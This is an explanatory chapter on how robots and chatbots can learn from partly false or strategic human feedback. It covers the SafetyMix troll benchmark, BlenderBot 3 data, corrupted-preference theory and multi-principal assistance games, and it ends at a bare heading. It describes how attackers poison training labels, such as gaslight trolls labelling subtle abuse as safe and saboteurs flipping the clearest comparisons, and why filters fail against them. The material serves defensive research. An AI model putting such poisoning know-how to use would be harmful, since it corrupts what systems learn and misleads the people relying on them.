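Check questions detect people who lie all the time, but a patient adversary answers them truthfully and lies only on a question that matters. After five correct replies, a robot that considers only two types of stranger puts the odds on honesty at 9⁵ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. If the stranger then lies about something important and the robot later finds out, the odds drop only to 6,561 to 1. The robot therefore treats the lie as a mistake and trusts the next answer almost as much as before.

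The robot could allow for a third type, the patient liar, who is right 90% of the time on checks but only 10% of the time on the important question. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 0.45 for an honest stranger, 0.45 for an ordinary liar and 0.10 for a patient one. Every correct reply makes the ordinary liar less likely. But the honest person and the patient liar answer checks equally well, so the odds between those two stay at 4.5 to 1 however many checks the robot asks. The expected accuracy of the stranger's answer to the important question therefore cannot exceed about 0.75. If more than a quarter of the people who pass every check were patient liars, this limit would fall below 0.7, and the robot should follow its own plan for the mug.

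Check questions would work better if the visitor couldn't tell them from real ones. If one question in five is a hidden check, somebody who tells five lies has a 67% chance of lying on at least one check. But a patient liar may need only one lie, which reduces the chance to 20%. Honest people also fail one check in ten, so a single failure is weak evidence of lying. Important questions are also hard to disguise. When the robot asks which pills belong to the grandfather, a visitor can probably guess that the question is real.

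### SafetyMix: a chatbot experiment with trolls

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how often each type of person lies. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested what happens when a learner has to work this out from the data. In SafetyMix, their chatbot benchmark from Meta AI, a classifier learns to sort messages into safe and unsafe using labels from a mixture of helpers and "trolls".

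The messages came from a pool of 30,000 written by paid workers, a tenth of them unsafe. Half of the pool was ordinary text, and the workers wrote the other half to be hard for a model to judge, for example by being offensive without swearing. The users who labelled the messages were simulated. Each experiment used 200 training messages, roughly ten per user, half from helpers and half from one type of troll. Ju and colleagues then measured errors on 1,000 clean messages, weighting safe and unsafe ones equally, so a classifier that always answers "safe" has a 50% error rate.

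Several filters have been compared, and all begin in the same way. The program divides the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. It treats a user's label as suspect if it differs from the prediction. Filtering by example removes each message with a suspect label. Filtering by user removes all messages from anyone whose share of suspect labels exceeds a threshold. The combined filter removes the worst users, then removes suspect messages from the rest.

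| Who joins the helpers | What they do | No filter | By example | By user | Combined | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Troll | Flips 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master troll | Flips 80% of labels, on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy troll | Labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe troll | Calls everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
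| Unsafe troll | Calls everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight troll | Sends only hard, unsafe messages and calls them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The percentages are error rates, and the perfect filter uses the trolls' true identities. Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter cut the error rate from 31% to 12%. When everyone was honest, the filter raised the error rate by only one percentage point.

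In Ju and colleagues' tests, knowing who sent a message helped most when the program could still accept or reject each message separately. Removing whole users did no better than removing single messages against any type of troll, and often did worse. A troll who flips 80% of labels still supplies some correct ones, and removing the user discards those too. Ju and colleagues' conclusion that methods that consider the user work best is therefore true only of some of those methods. Even with the combined filter, which caught 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, only 54% of what was removed was bad.

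A further method, called PURR, blends the two kinds of evidence in one score:

score(x) = αf(x) + (1 − α)g(the same user's other messages).

Here f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose, g is the average of f over the user's other messages, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a user labels a message safe and the model gives that label a probability of 0.6. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.75 if g is 0.9, and 0.4 if g is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the program keeps the label in the first case and drops it in the second. Of the user-based filters, only PURR did no harm when everyone was honest, but it left an error rate of 15% against ordinary trolls.

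### Why gaslight trolls beat the filters

None of the methods improved on ordinary training when the trolls sent only hard, unsafe messages and labelled them safe. The combined filter raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the combination of hard messages and one-sided labels, which leaves the training data with no correctly labelled messages of this kind.

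If the helpers' messages are unsafe as often as those in the pool, about ten of their 100 messages carry a correct "unsafe" label. The trolls add 100 unsafe messages labelled "safe". The filter judges everyone against a model trained on this mixture, which learns that subtle abuse is safe. The model's predictions therefore tend to match the trolls' labels, which makes the trolls look reliable, and are more likely to contradict helpers who call something unsafe. The filter by example found just 12% of the gaslight examples, and 71% of what it removed was something else.

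That can't be the whole explanation, because when the program filtered by user, it removed 63% of the trolls' examples and nothing from other users, yet its error rate rose to 38%, the worst result in the table. Ju and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that the program also chose its settings using a handful of examples from the same mixed group of users.

For example, a visitor might show a household robot only gold-rimmed mugs and always say "dishwasher". If nobody else has taught the robot about gold rims, it has no correct example to compare with the visitor's. Asking more people about plain mugs wouldn't help. A few lessons on gold-rimmed mugs from somebody the robot has good reason to trust might help, although SafetyMix did not test this.

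SafetyMix is a limited test. Half of the users were trolls, all users followed fixed rules, and the classifier trained only once, so the trolls could not adapt to the filter. The test also covered only six scripted types of troll, so its results don't guarantee that the filter would work against the worst possible adversary.

Later work on data labelling found a similar weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested filters on simulated annotators who always give the most common answer. CrowdTruth, a filter that flags people who disagree with the rest, failed to remove these annotators because they agree with others quite often on questions where opinions vary. Real low-effort annotators also seemed less random than such filters assume.

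### What the public told BlenderBot 3

Meta also collected data from real users by putting its chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website in August 2022 and inviting visitors to mark its replies with a thumbs up or down. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that Meta retrained the model in large batches rather than during conversations, which left time to inspect the data first.

Ju and colleagues tested their filters on 527 messages from these conversations, and PURR again identified bad messages better than the filter by example. They did not train a chatbot on the filtered messages, so the test measured only detection.

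A larger analysis by Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, covers more than 227,000 conversations. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety program had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. By that measure, about 30% of users tested the bot's limits or sent toxic messages. Paid workers then judged samples of the messages and of the replies that users had rated.

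| Judged good by paid workers | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| What people wrote | 75% | 46% |
| Bot's replies with no rating | 85% | 77% |
| Bot's replies that users liked | 92% | 81% |
| Bot's replies that users called off topic | 39% | 36% |

The people in adversarial conversations wrote far worse messages, but their ratings were informative. Replies they liked were better than replies they left unrated, and they recognised off-topic replies about as well as everyone else. Xu and colleagues infer that much of this feedback was genuine. A robot that ignored everyone who had ever been rude to it would lose useful feedback. It should track each person's behaviour separately from the accuracy of their feedback.

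Filtering out suspicious users raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0% in a chatbot's model for predicting whether a reply is good. Training the model on paid workers' labels instead raised accuracy to 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels. This comparison favours the paid workers, because people doing the same job also labelled the test data. Still, using careful labels from a known source improved this model far more than filtering out suspicious users did.

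How the model used the data also mattered. When a smaller version of BlenderBot 3 imitated everything people had written, the share of its replies that the prediction model rated good fell from 83% to 79%. When it learned from its own past replies, which the prediction model had sorted into good and bad, the share rose to 90%, and a second round raised it to 94.5%. Paid workers rated 94.4% of the full-sized version's replies good, up from 85.3%.

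Hostility also depended on the setting. The users Xu and colleagues recruited through a small advertisement, before the press reported on the bot, had far fewer adversarial conversations. In an earlier role-playing game, where players earned points for staying in character, most behaved well.

### Learning from an opponent

Sometimes a robot can use a person's opposition directly. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked people to snatch objects out of a simulated robot's hand. The robot picked an object up, and the person then pulled it in one of six directions. If c is the penalty for losing the object, the robot's reward was

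- 0 if it failed to pick the object up,
- 1 if it picked the object up and kept hold of it,
- 1 − c if the person pulled it free.

A robot that practises alone gets the full reward for any grasp that lifts the object, even a precarious one. Penalising the robot when a tug dislodges the object teaches it to prefer grasps that hold.

Twenty-five people took part, five for each object, for about ten minutes each. The experimenters told them to make the robot fail but not that it was learning. Afterwards, a program tested each robot on 50 attempts with random pulls. These are the shares of attempts in which the robot kept hold of the object, with the last column averaged over five people:

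| Object | Practised alone | Simulated adversary | Human adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 4% | 38% | 40% |
| Stick | 18% | 54% | 67% |
| T-shape | 34% | 54% | 47% |
| Round nut | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| Half nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |

The robots trained against people did significantly better than those that had practised alone, and most of the difference came from the bottle and the stick. The nuts have curved parts that are easy to grasp firmly, so a robot could find a good grip by luck. Duan and colleagues had expected people to be better adversaries than the simulated one, since people can see where a grip is weak, but they found no significant difference. People did have an advantage with the stick, which often came loose only when pulled along its length, whereas almost any pull dislodged the bottle. At least one participant felt sorry for the robot and stopped using the pulls it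 had trouble resisting.

This method works with an adversary because the robot could see for itself whether it still held the object, so nobody could deceive it about the result. It also knew what the person was trying to do, which makes the person much like the known liar whose answers the robot can reverse. This reasoning doesn't carry over to lies. A child who tugs at a delivery robot's lid might help it learn to keep the lid shut, but could not help it by falsely telling it that the lid was already shut.

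### What changes for a robot

SafetyMix had about ten messages from each user, and a robot in a public place will often get fewer. When Short and colleagues left their robot in an atrium, most people in the pilot sessions left after one or two steps of the task. Raykar and Yu report the same problem online, where many people label so few items that their reliability is uncertain. They therefore rank people by the lower end of a range of plausible scores, so a newcomer ranks high only after labelling enough items well. Short tests are also weak evidence, since someone who guesses at random on four two-choice check questions gets at least three right 31% of the time.

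A robot has to recognise people by face or voice, whereas a website can attach each message to an account. If the robot confuses an honest flatmate with a liar who speaks just as often, their combined record has an accuracy of 0.5, and the robot can't use input from either. People can also deceive it by posing as somebody with a good record, or by returning as a stranger after ruining their own. A home robot meets the same few people for years, so it can identify them and establish their track records more easily than a robot on a pavement can.

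The largest difference between a robot and a chatbot is that a robot's mistakes can physically injure someone. Microsoft could switch Tay off, and Meta could filter BlenderBot's data before the next round of training. A robot can also store what people say and review it before learning from it, but it often has to act at once. Suppose it is about to hand somebody a pan that is equally likely to be hot or cool. Handing over a cool pan is worth +10, a hot one −1,000, and waiting 0. The robot should hand it over only if the probability that it is cool exceeds 1,000/1,010, or about 0.990. If a speaker who is right nine times in ten says the pan is cool, the probability rises to 0.90. A second, equally reliable and independent speaker who says the same raises it to 0.988, which is still too low. A third would be enough, unless the three had agreed on their answer beforehand. With a temperature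 sensor, the robot could check the pan itself and would not have to trust any of them.

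## How much false feedback can a learner withstand?

A robot can use a sensor to check whether a pan is hot, but it depends on people to tell it their preferences, and some of what they say may be false. SafetyMix measured the damage done by six scripted types of troll. Theorists try to prove a limit on the damage from any attack in which the attacker controls no more than a certain amount of the feedback.

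### What the attacker may do

Such a proof starts from a contamination model, which specifies what an attacker can change and how much of it. Suppose people compare pairs of recorded attempts at a task, and the robot stores a label for each pair showing which attempt the person preferred. Researchers make four main assumptions about how labels go wrong:

- **Random flips.** Each label reverses with probability ε, whatever it was about. This describes slips better than sabotage.
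- **A fixed fraction.** An attacker reads the finished set of N comparisons and rewrites up to εN of them.
- **A flip budget.** Labels arrive one at a time, and the attacker can reverse at most C of them in total.
- **Sight of the true label.** The attacker learns the honest answer before deciding whether to reverse it, and so never wastes a flip on a label that was already wrong. An attacker with a budget may have this advantage too.

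Researchers do not name corruption models consistently. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, use "Huber contamination" for a model in which each data point has a probability ε of being whatever the attacker wants. Other authors use it for an attacker who reads the data before choosing which records to change, which is harder to defend against.

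Collecting more data also shrinks the share of comparisons that a fixed budget of flips can corrupt. Twenty flips are 2% of 1,000 comparisons but only 0.02% of 100,000. More data doesn't help in this way against a fixed fraction, because the number of flips grows with the number of comparisons.

### What flipped labels do to a reward

Suppose people who compare the dishwasher with the cupboard pick the dishwasher 80% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If labels flip at random, a true preference rate p appears to the robot as

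p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With ε = 0.2, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the inferred gap falls to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. At ε = 0.5, the robot sees a rate of 0.5 whatever people prefer, so the data carry no information about their preferences. If the robot knows ε, and ε isn't 0.5, it can solve the equation for p, but in the ε = 0.2 example it needs about 3.8 times as many comparisons to estimate p as precisely as it could from clean labels.

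Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels shrinks the reward gap between two options without reversing it. It can still reverse a decision that combines several gaps, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. For example, if keeping hot coffee away from people wins 99% of comparisons and two small conveniences each win 80%, the gap for safety is 4.60 and the gaps for the conveniences total 2.77. After 20% of the labels flip, safety wins 79.4% of comparisons and its gap falls to 1.35, while the conveniences' gaps total 1.51. A robot that adds up rewards would then give up safety to get both conveniences.

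An attacker who chooses which labels to flip does more damage than the same number of random flips. If 80 of 100 labels favour the dishwasher, 20 random flips leave about 68, but an attacker who flips only "dishwasher" labels leaves 60. With 31 flips, the attacker reverses the preference. The attacker can also concentrate on a few questions. Suppose the robot has 1,000 comparisons, 20 for each of 50 pairs, and the better option wins 16 of every 20. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can flip 50 labels, and reversing a pair takes seven, so the attacker can reverse seven of the 50 pairs and leave the rest almost unchanged.

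### An error term for every comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R3M, which assumes that false labels are rare and lets the robot treat individual labels as errors. The probability that a person prefers attempt w to attempt l becomes

σ(r(w) − r(l) + δ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a reward gap into a probability, and δ stands for whatever bias or malice affected that one label. With a free δ for each label, the model could explain any data at all. Training therefore adds a penalty of λ|δ| for each one, which keeps many of them at exactly zero.

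For a given reward function, the best δ is

max{ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(w) − r(l)), 0}.

Suppose λ is 0.4, and the robot currently rates the attempt the person chose 2 points below the other. The formula gives δ = 0.41 + 2 = 2.41. In ordinary training, such a surprising label would pull on the reward gap with a strength of 0.88, out of a maximum of 1. The error term reduces the pull to 0.4. In general, λ is the strongest pull any single label can have.

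Bukharin and colleagues prove that with s false labels among n, the squared error in the learned reward is at most on the order of s/n, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. More data therefore drives the error toward zero if s stays fixed, but if false labels are a constant share ε of the data, the s/n term stays at ε however large n becomes.

However, the theorem doesn't show that the error terms help. It sets λ to 1 on the scale used above, and because no label's pull can exceed 1, every δ is then zero. R3M becomes ordinary maximum likelihood, which fits the labels as given, so the same bound holds for a learner with no defence against false labels.

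Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, using labels that a program generated from the true reward. In the hardest condition, the program flipped the clearest comparisons, as a saboteur might. The table gives average returns over ten runs, scaled so that 1 is the return of a robot that knows the true reward. The first number in each cell is for ordinary training and the second for R3M.

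| Simulated robot | 6.25% flipped | 12.5% flipped | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine cases, but the runs varied widely, and with a quarter of the labels flipped neither method produced a useful robot. The researchers also chose each method's settings by the return of the finished policy, a score that a household robot doesn't have. They also tested a version of R3M on a language model, using dialogue comparisons from real people. The trained model's answers beat the starting model's 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the standard method, as judged by another language model.

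### Trimming the data and planning for the worst

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who reads the whole data set and can rewrite an ε share of it, including the recorded motions. In its general form, their defence has three steps:

1. Fit the reward function to the (1 − ε)N comparisons that it explains best. The program fits all the data, drops the comparisons that fit worst, fits again, and repeats this until the fit stops improving.
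2. Collect every reward function that explains the data nearly as well. The margin for "nearly" widens with ε.
3. Choose the behaviour whose worst-case reward over this set is highest.

The last step is called pessimistic planning. Suppose the robot estimates that putting the mug in the dishwasher is worth 4 points more than leaving it on the counter. If the set allows an error of 3 points either way, the dishwasher is worth at least 1 point more, and the robot uses it. If the set allows an error of 6, the dishwasher could be worth 2 points less, so the robot leaves the mug where it is. The more corruption the robot allows for, the more often it will stick to a familiar option.

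This example uses one pair of options to show what trimming and error terms can and can't correct. Every row has 100 labels and a true gap of 1.39 between the options.

| Labels for "dishwasher" | Ordinary fit | Error terms, λ = 0.4 | Trimming 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (no flips) | 1.39 | 2.20 | No finite value |
| 68 (20 random flips) | 0.75 | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| 60 (an attacker flips 20) | 0.41 | 1.01 | 1.10 |

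Both defences help when somebody has tampered with the labels, but they make the results worse if all the labels are honest. In the first row, trimming deletes all 20 honest votes for the cupboard, so the remaining votes wrongly suggest that everyone agrees. With only one pair, neither method can distinguish a dissenting answer from a false one. Larger data sets make this easier, because many comparisons depend on the same features and a false label may conflict with the others. Even then, the robot needs a reasonable value for λ or ε.

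How much reward the robot can lose to the attacker depends on coverage, meaning how thoroughly the recorded attempts vary the features that matter. If they vary every feature in every combination of directions, Mandal and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that is almost proportional to ε. Under two weaker conditions, their bounds grow with √ε or with the fourth root of ε. For ε = 0.01, the three values are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, before multiplying by constants that differ between the cases. To halve the bound, the robot's owners would have to cut the corruption to a half, a quarter or a sixteenth, respectively. Collecting more data reduces only the sampling error. Mandal and colleagues mention preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave tests on practical systems to future work.

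Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the approach to several agents, each with its own reward function and its own label on every comparison. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. The error is the total that the agents could still gain through such changes. With n agents and m comparisons, the bound on this error is of the order of nε + n/√m under full coverage, ignoring slowly growing factors. If the data cover only an equilibrium and each agent's departures from it, the first term becomes n√ε. Again, more data shrinks only the second term.

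The methods that find a Nash equilibrium have to examine every joint policy, which is impractical. A third method runs much faster because it finds only a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents can coordinate through a shared random signal. Nika and colleagues ran no experiments, and they leave open whether any method could improve on √ε when coverage is limited.

### Limiting a label before anyone gives it

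A robot that learns while it works can't trim a finished data set. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) consider a learner that acts, receives one comparison between its latest attempt and a fixed reference attempt, and then acts again. The learner can't ask about the same attempt twice. An adversary sees the true label of each comparison before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip up to C labels over K attempts.

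Their defence is to decide how much a comparison will count before the label arrives. A false label does most harm where the robot knows least, because few other labels contradict it there. The algorithm therefore computes an uncertainty score u for the comparison from the features of the attempt, and gives the comparison the weight

w = min(1, χ/u),

where χ is a cap chosen in advance. Suppose χ is 0.2. In an unfamiliar situation with u = 1, the label gets a weight of 0.2. In a familiar one with u = 0.2, it gets full weight. In both cases, w × u is 0.2, so C false labels can shift the estimate by at most 0.2 × C on the algorithm's scale. If the weight depended on the label, an attacker who controlled the label would partly control the weight as well.

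Ni and Lai also judge the robot by its bad days. Their measure, conditional value-at-risk, is the average reward over the worst share α of attempts. If eight of ten attempts earn 10 points and the other two earn −10 and −30, the ordinary average is 4, but the average of the worst fifth is −20. When the robot knows how its actions change the world, the total regret (reward lost by this measure compared with the best policy) is at most of the order of

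(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

Here d is the number of features and κ measures how sensitively people's answers respond to the reward. The first term is the regret from learning from honest people, and the second is the regret added by the flips, which is proportional to C. If we focus on the worst fifth of attempts instead of the average, the first term grows by a factor of 2.2 and the second by a factor of 5. The regret per attempt shrinks towards zero as K grows if C stays fixed, but not if the adversary flips a constant share of the labels.

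Ni and Lai tested the method on a small artificial problem with nine possible choices and four outcomes, over 6,000 attempts. With 20 flipped labels, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but gave every label full weight. A learner that assumed no labels were corrupted could end up with even lower regret, because it explored less cautiously. But with 80 flipped labels, the range of rewards that learner considered plausible excluded the true one at some point in all ten trials. The theorem covers the worst attack, and in milder cases the method's added caution can increase regret overall.

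The designers must also give the algorithm an upper limit on C. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the robot learns slowly from everyone.

### When most teachers are bad

All these defences assume that honest feedback outweighs false feedback. When it doesn't, the learner can't tell from the answers alone whom to believe, but an algorithm can still narrow the choice to a few candidates.

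Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, call this list-decodable learning. An unknown share h of the data is genuine and the rest can be anything. The algorithm returns a short list of estimates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. The list can be short because a false answer is listed only if it has about as much support in the data as the true one, and the data contain at most 1/h separate groups of that size.

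Suppose the robot has 100 recordings of where people put a mug down. Thirty cluster around the left end of the counter, 30 around the middle and 40 around the right end. If at least 30 are genuine, the robot keeps all three places as candidates. When the recordings have many features, the groups overlap and are harder to find, and most of the mathematics in the paper deals with that problem. With SafetyMix's gaslight trolls, only about 9% of the labels on unsafe messages were correct, so a list of candidates might need 11 entries.

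A trusted person can then pick from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, in which a small amount of trusted data makes a large amount of untrusted data usable. Suppose the robot has narrowed a complicated reward function down to four candidates. Two well-chosen yes-or-no questions can separate them. If the trusted person is right nine times in ten, the robot can ask each question about three different mugs and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, each majority is right 97% of the time, and the robot picks the correct candidate about 94% of the time. Six answers are therefore enough to choose between the four candidates, though they would be far too few to teach the robot the whole reward function.

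Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) had proved a related result in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. A crowd rates many items, but only a share h of the raters are reliable. A manager rates a few items personally and wants to collect nearly all the good ones in the full set, with at most a share t of bad ones mixed in. If a share b of the items is good, it is enough for the manager to rate about 1/(bt²) items and each crowd member about 1/(bh³t⁴), ignoring constants and logarithms. Neither number grows with the size of the crowd or the number of items in the set.

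That is a striking result for a website, but the number of ratings required is discouraging for a household. With h = 0.3, b = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the manager rates about 200 items, but every other person has to rate about 740,000.

### From the theorems to a kitchen

The amount of data is the most obvious obstacle for a physical robot. One of the √ε bounds by Mandal and colleagues requires on the order of T²d⁴/ε² comparisons for a task with T steps and d features. With ten steps, five features and 1% corruption, that is about 625 million comparisons, ignoring constants, which would take about 20 years at one per second, day and night. This many comparisons is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the method could work with far less data, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

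Correlated answers give the robot less information than the same number of independent ones. The proofs allow for false answers coordinated in any way, but they generally assume that the honest data are independent. Suppose five people in a household each give 20 comparisons, and each person's answers have a correlation of 0.3 with one another. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 100 comparisons carry only as much information as 100/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 15, independent ones. The robot also changes the behaviour it learns from. For example, people may stop rinsing mugs once it starts putting them all in the dishwasher. Pollatos and colleagues address that problem and prove an error bound proportional to √ε, but they too assume independent samples in each round of training.

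In a home, ε also depends on how many answers each person gives. If one of five people is hostile and everyone gives equally many answers, ε is 20%. If the hostile person supplies 60% of the answers, honest feedback is in the minority even though four of the five people are honest. A sensible precaution is to cap each person's total influence as well as each label's, which brings ε back to 20%. This works only if the robot recognises people reliably, and the theorems here do not cover mistaken identity.

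A robot has one advantage over the learner that Mandal and colleagues consider, because it records its own movements. A visitor can lie about which attempt was better but can't easily alter the recording. Ni and Lai's assumption that only the labels are false therefore fits a robot fairly well. However, none of the experiments described here used a physical robot or a live human adversary.

Most of these methods need a value for ε, which nobody in a household knows. A trusted person could help estimate it by answering some of the same comparisons again. If she disagrees with 4 out of 20 stored labels, the best estimate of the disagreement rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. Even a precise disagreement rate would not measure the share of false labels, because some of the people she disagrees with may want something else.

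## What if teachers disagree or misreport to get their way?

Two people who live together can give a robot contradictory answers without either being wrong, because they want different things. The robot then has to decide how much each person's wishes count. Once people realise their answers affect that decision, they have a reason to exaggerate.

### When exaggerating pays

Ana and Ben share a robot that has one free hour every evening. A tidy kitchen is worth 10 to Ana, who doesn't care about the garden. A well-kept garden is worth 10 to Ben, who doesn't care about the kitchen. The robot can split the hour and finish half of each job, or spend it all in the kitchen and finish three quarters of that job. It picks the plan with the higher combined reward. Ana knows this, so she says that garden work annoys her and is worth −10 to her.

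| Plan | Ana's true reward | Ben's true reward | True total | Total after Ana's lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the hour | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Kitchen only | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Ana gains 2.5 points from the lie and Ben loses 5. If Ben replies that kitchen work is worth −10 to him, both plans have a reported total of 0 and the robot can't choose between them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a case with the same structure to show that existing methods reward lying.

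Ana is a strategic teacher. She misreports her preferences to get her way but, unlike an adversarial teacher, she doesn't want the robot to fail and will honestly show it how to wipe a worktop. Defences that rely on most feedback being honest may not work here, because everyone in a household may have a motive to exaggerate. But a strategic teacher will stop lying if it no longer helps her get her way.

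### One robot with several principals

The assistance game has one human, whose reward the robot shares. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extend it to N humans, or principals, each with a private reward function Rᵢ. The robot tries to maximise a combination of these, such as the sum

W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N,

or the reward of whoever is worst off. Each human tries to maximise only their own Rᵢ, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

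In the version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, people first demonstrate what they want and the robot then acts. With a common learning method, the robot matches the average of the demonstrations on every feature. Suppose Ana wants 40 minutes of kitchen work and Ben demonstrates 20. If Ana honestly demonstrates 40, the robot does 30. If she demonstrates 60, the robot does the 40 she wanted. With N people, someone who wants to control the result should demonstrate N times what they want minus the sum of what everyone else demonstrated, or as near to it as they can get.

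Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) prove in a second paper, also with the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, that a computer can work out such a lie quickly even for long demonstrations. Whether lying helps a teacher depends on what the other teachers want. In the first paper's simulated grid world, one teacher did best by being honest when the other wanted something similar, but gained by misleading the robot when the other wanted something quite different.

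### Gibbard's theorem

A better learning algorithm won't remove the problem, because of a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. A procedure is called straightforward if every person has a best input that doesn't depend on what the others do. Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences and a straightforward procedure can produce at least three different outcomes, one person alone decides the outcome.

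He extended the result in 1978 to procedures that involve chance. A straightforward procedure of this kind must amount to a lottery over simpler procedures, each of which either lets one person choose or allows only two outcomes. For example, the robot could draw a name every evening and do what that person wants. Neither Ana nor Ben would gain by lying, but the average total would be 8.75 instead of the 10 that honest answers would have produced.

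The theorem applies to any robot that turns several people's demonstrations into one behaviour, whatever algorithm it uses. Fickinger and colleagues consider the usual ways round it and find them unsuitable. Voting theorists often assume that everyone has one ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it, but a household task may have several good solutions with bad ones in between. Auctions keep bidders honest by making them pay, but people don't normally pay their robot. The robot also can't rely on it being too hard for people to compute which lie would help them.

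### When demonstrating is real work

The theorem assumes that an input is just a message, which teachers give up nothing by sending. A demonstration is different if it also completes part of the task. Fickinger and colleagues study this case in a "bandit apprentice" game, named after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that mathematicians use to model repeated choice.

Suppose three flatmates teach a robot which room to clean. Each knows what a clean kitchen, bathroom or hall is worth to them, and each person's three values add up to 1. They take turns operating the robot by remote control, and every turn cleans a room. The robot sees which room each person chose but not what it was worth to them. It then takes over and cleans the room that most people chose, picking at random if there is a tie.

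Ana values the kitchen at 0.5, the bathroom at 0.4 and the hall at 0.1. Ben chooses the bathroom and Cleo the hall. If Ana honestly chooses the kitchen, the three rooms tie and she can expect 0.33 from the robot's turn. If she chooses the bathroom, it wins and she gets 0.40.

| | Ana chooses the kitchen (honest) | Ana chooses the bathroom (lie) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing is only a vote | 0.33 | 0.40 |
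| Her choice also cleans the room | 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83 | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 |

Ana gains by lying when she only has to name a room. When she has to clean it, she loses 0.10 on her own turn to gain 0.07 on the robot's, so she does better by being honest. But she would still do better by lying if she valued the bathroom at 0.45 and the hall at 0.05, because lying would give her 0.90 and honesty only 0.83. In their second paper, Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, with three voters and three options, a third of all possible preferences can make lying worthwhile when voting takes no work, but only a ninth when each vote is also a turn of work.

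They call a game collegial if people earn a large enough share of the reward through their own work. Let v be the weight a person gives to the result of their own demonstration, relative to what the robot does afterwards. The person then maximises

v × Rᵢ(own demonstration) + Rᵢ(robot's behaviour).

This works for a single choice because, if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, choosing anything but your favourite loses you at least v × 1, while influencing the robot can gain you at most M. Honesty is therefore always best when v is greater than M, whatever procedure the robot uses. If rewards aren't whole numbers, v must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anybody's best option and their next best.

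Repeated turns have the same effect as a larger v. To change her vote, Ana would have to choose another room on at least half of her T turns. She would lose at least 0.05T and gain at most 0.5, so more than ten turns are enough to keep her honest if the robot will clean only once. If it will clean a hundred times, the same argument holds only if Ana has more than a thousand turns. In a grid-world simulation, the strategic teacher became honest only when v was above about 100.

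That is a serious limitation, because people buy a robot to do most of the work. The idea is better suited to a robot that helps a team whose members still do the job themselves than to one that takes the job over. It also suggests that designers should learn from what people do when the outcome matters to them, not from survey answers. Fickinger and colleagues argue that the chatbot Tay would have avoided trouble if it had learned from people's work accounts, where posting abuse has consequences.

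Even honest demonstrations may not reveal a good compromise. Suppose Ana values three dinners at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second dinner has the highest total, 0.8, but neither of them would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, so each person has to move on to their next favourite. The robot then picks at random, favouring options that people chose early. Here it would pick the second dinner about 30% of the time. The method guarantees only that the total is within a factor of about √(M log M) of the best possible, where M now stands for the number of options.

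### What a median can and cannot do

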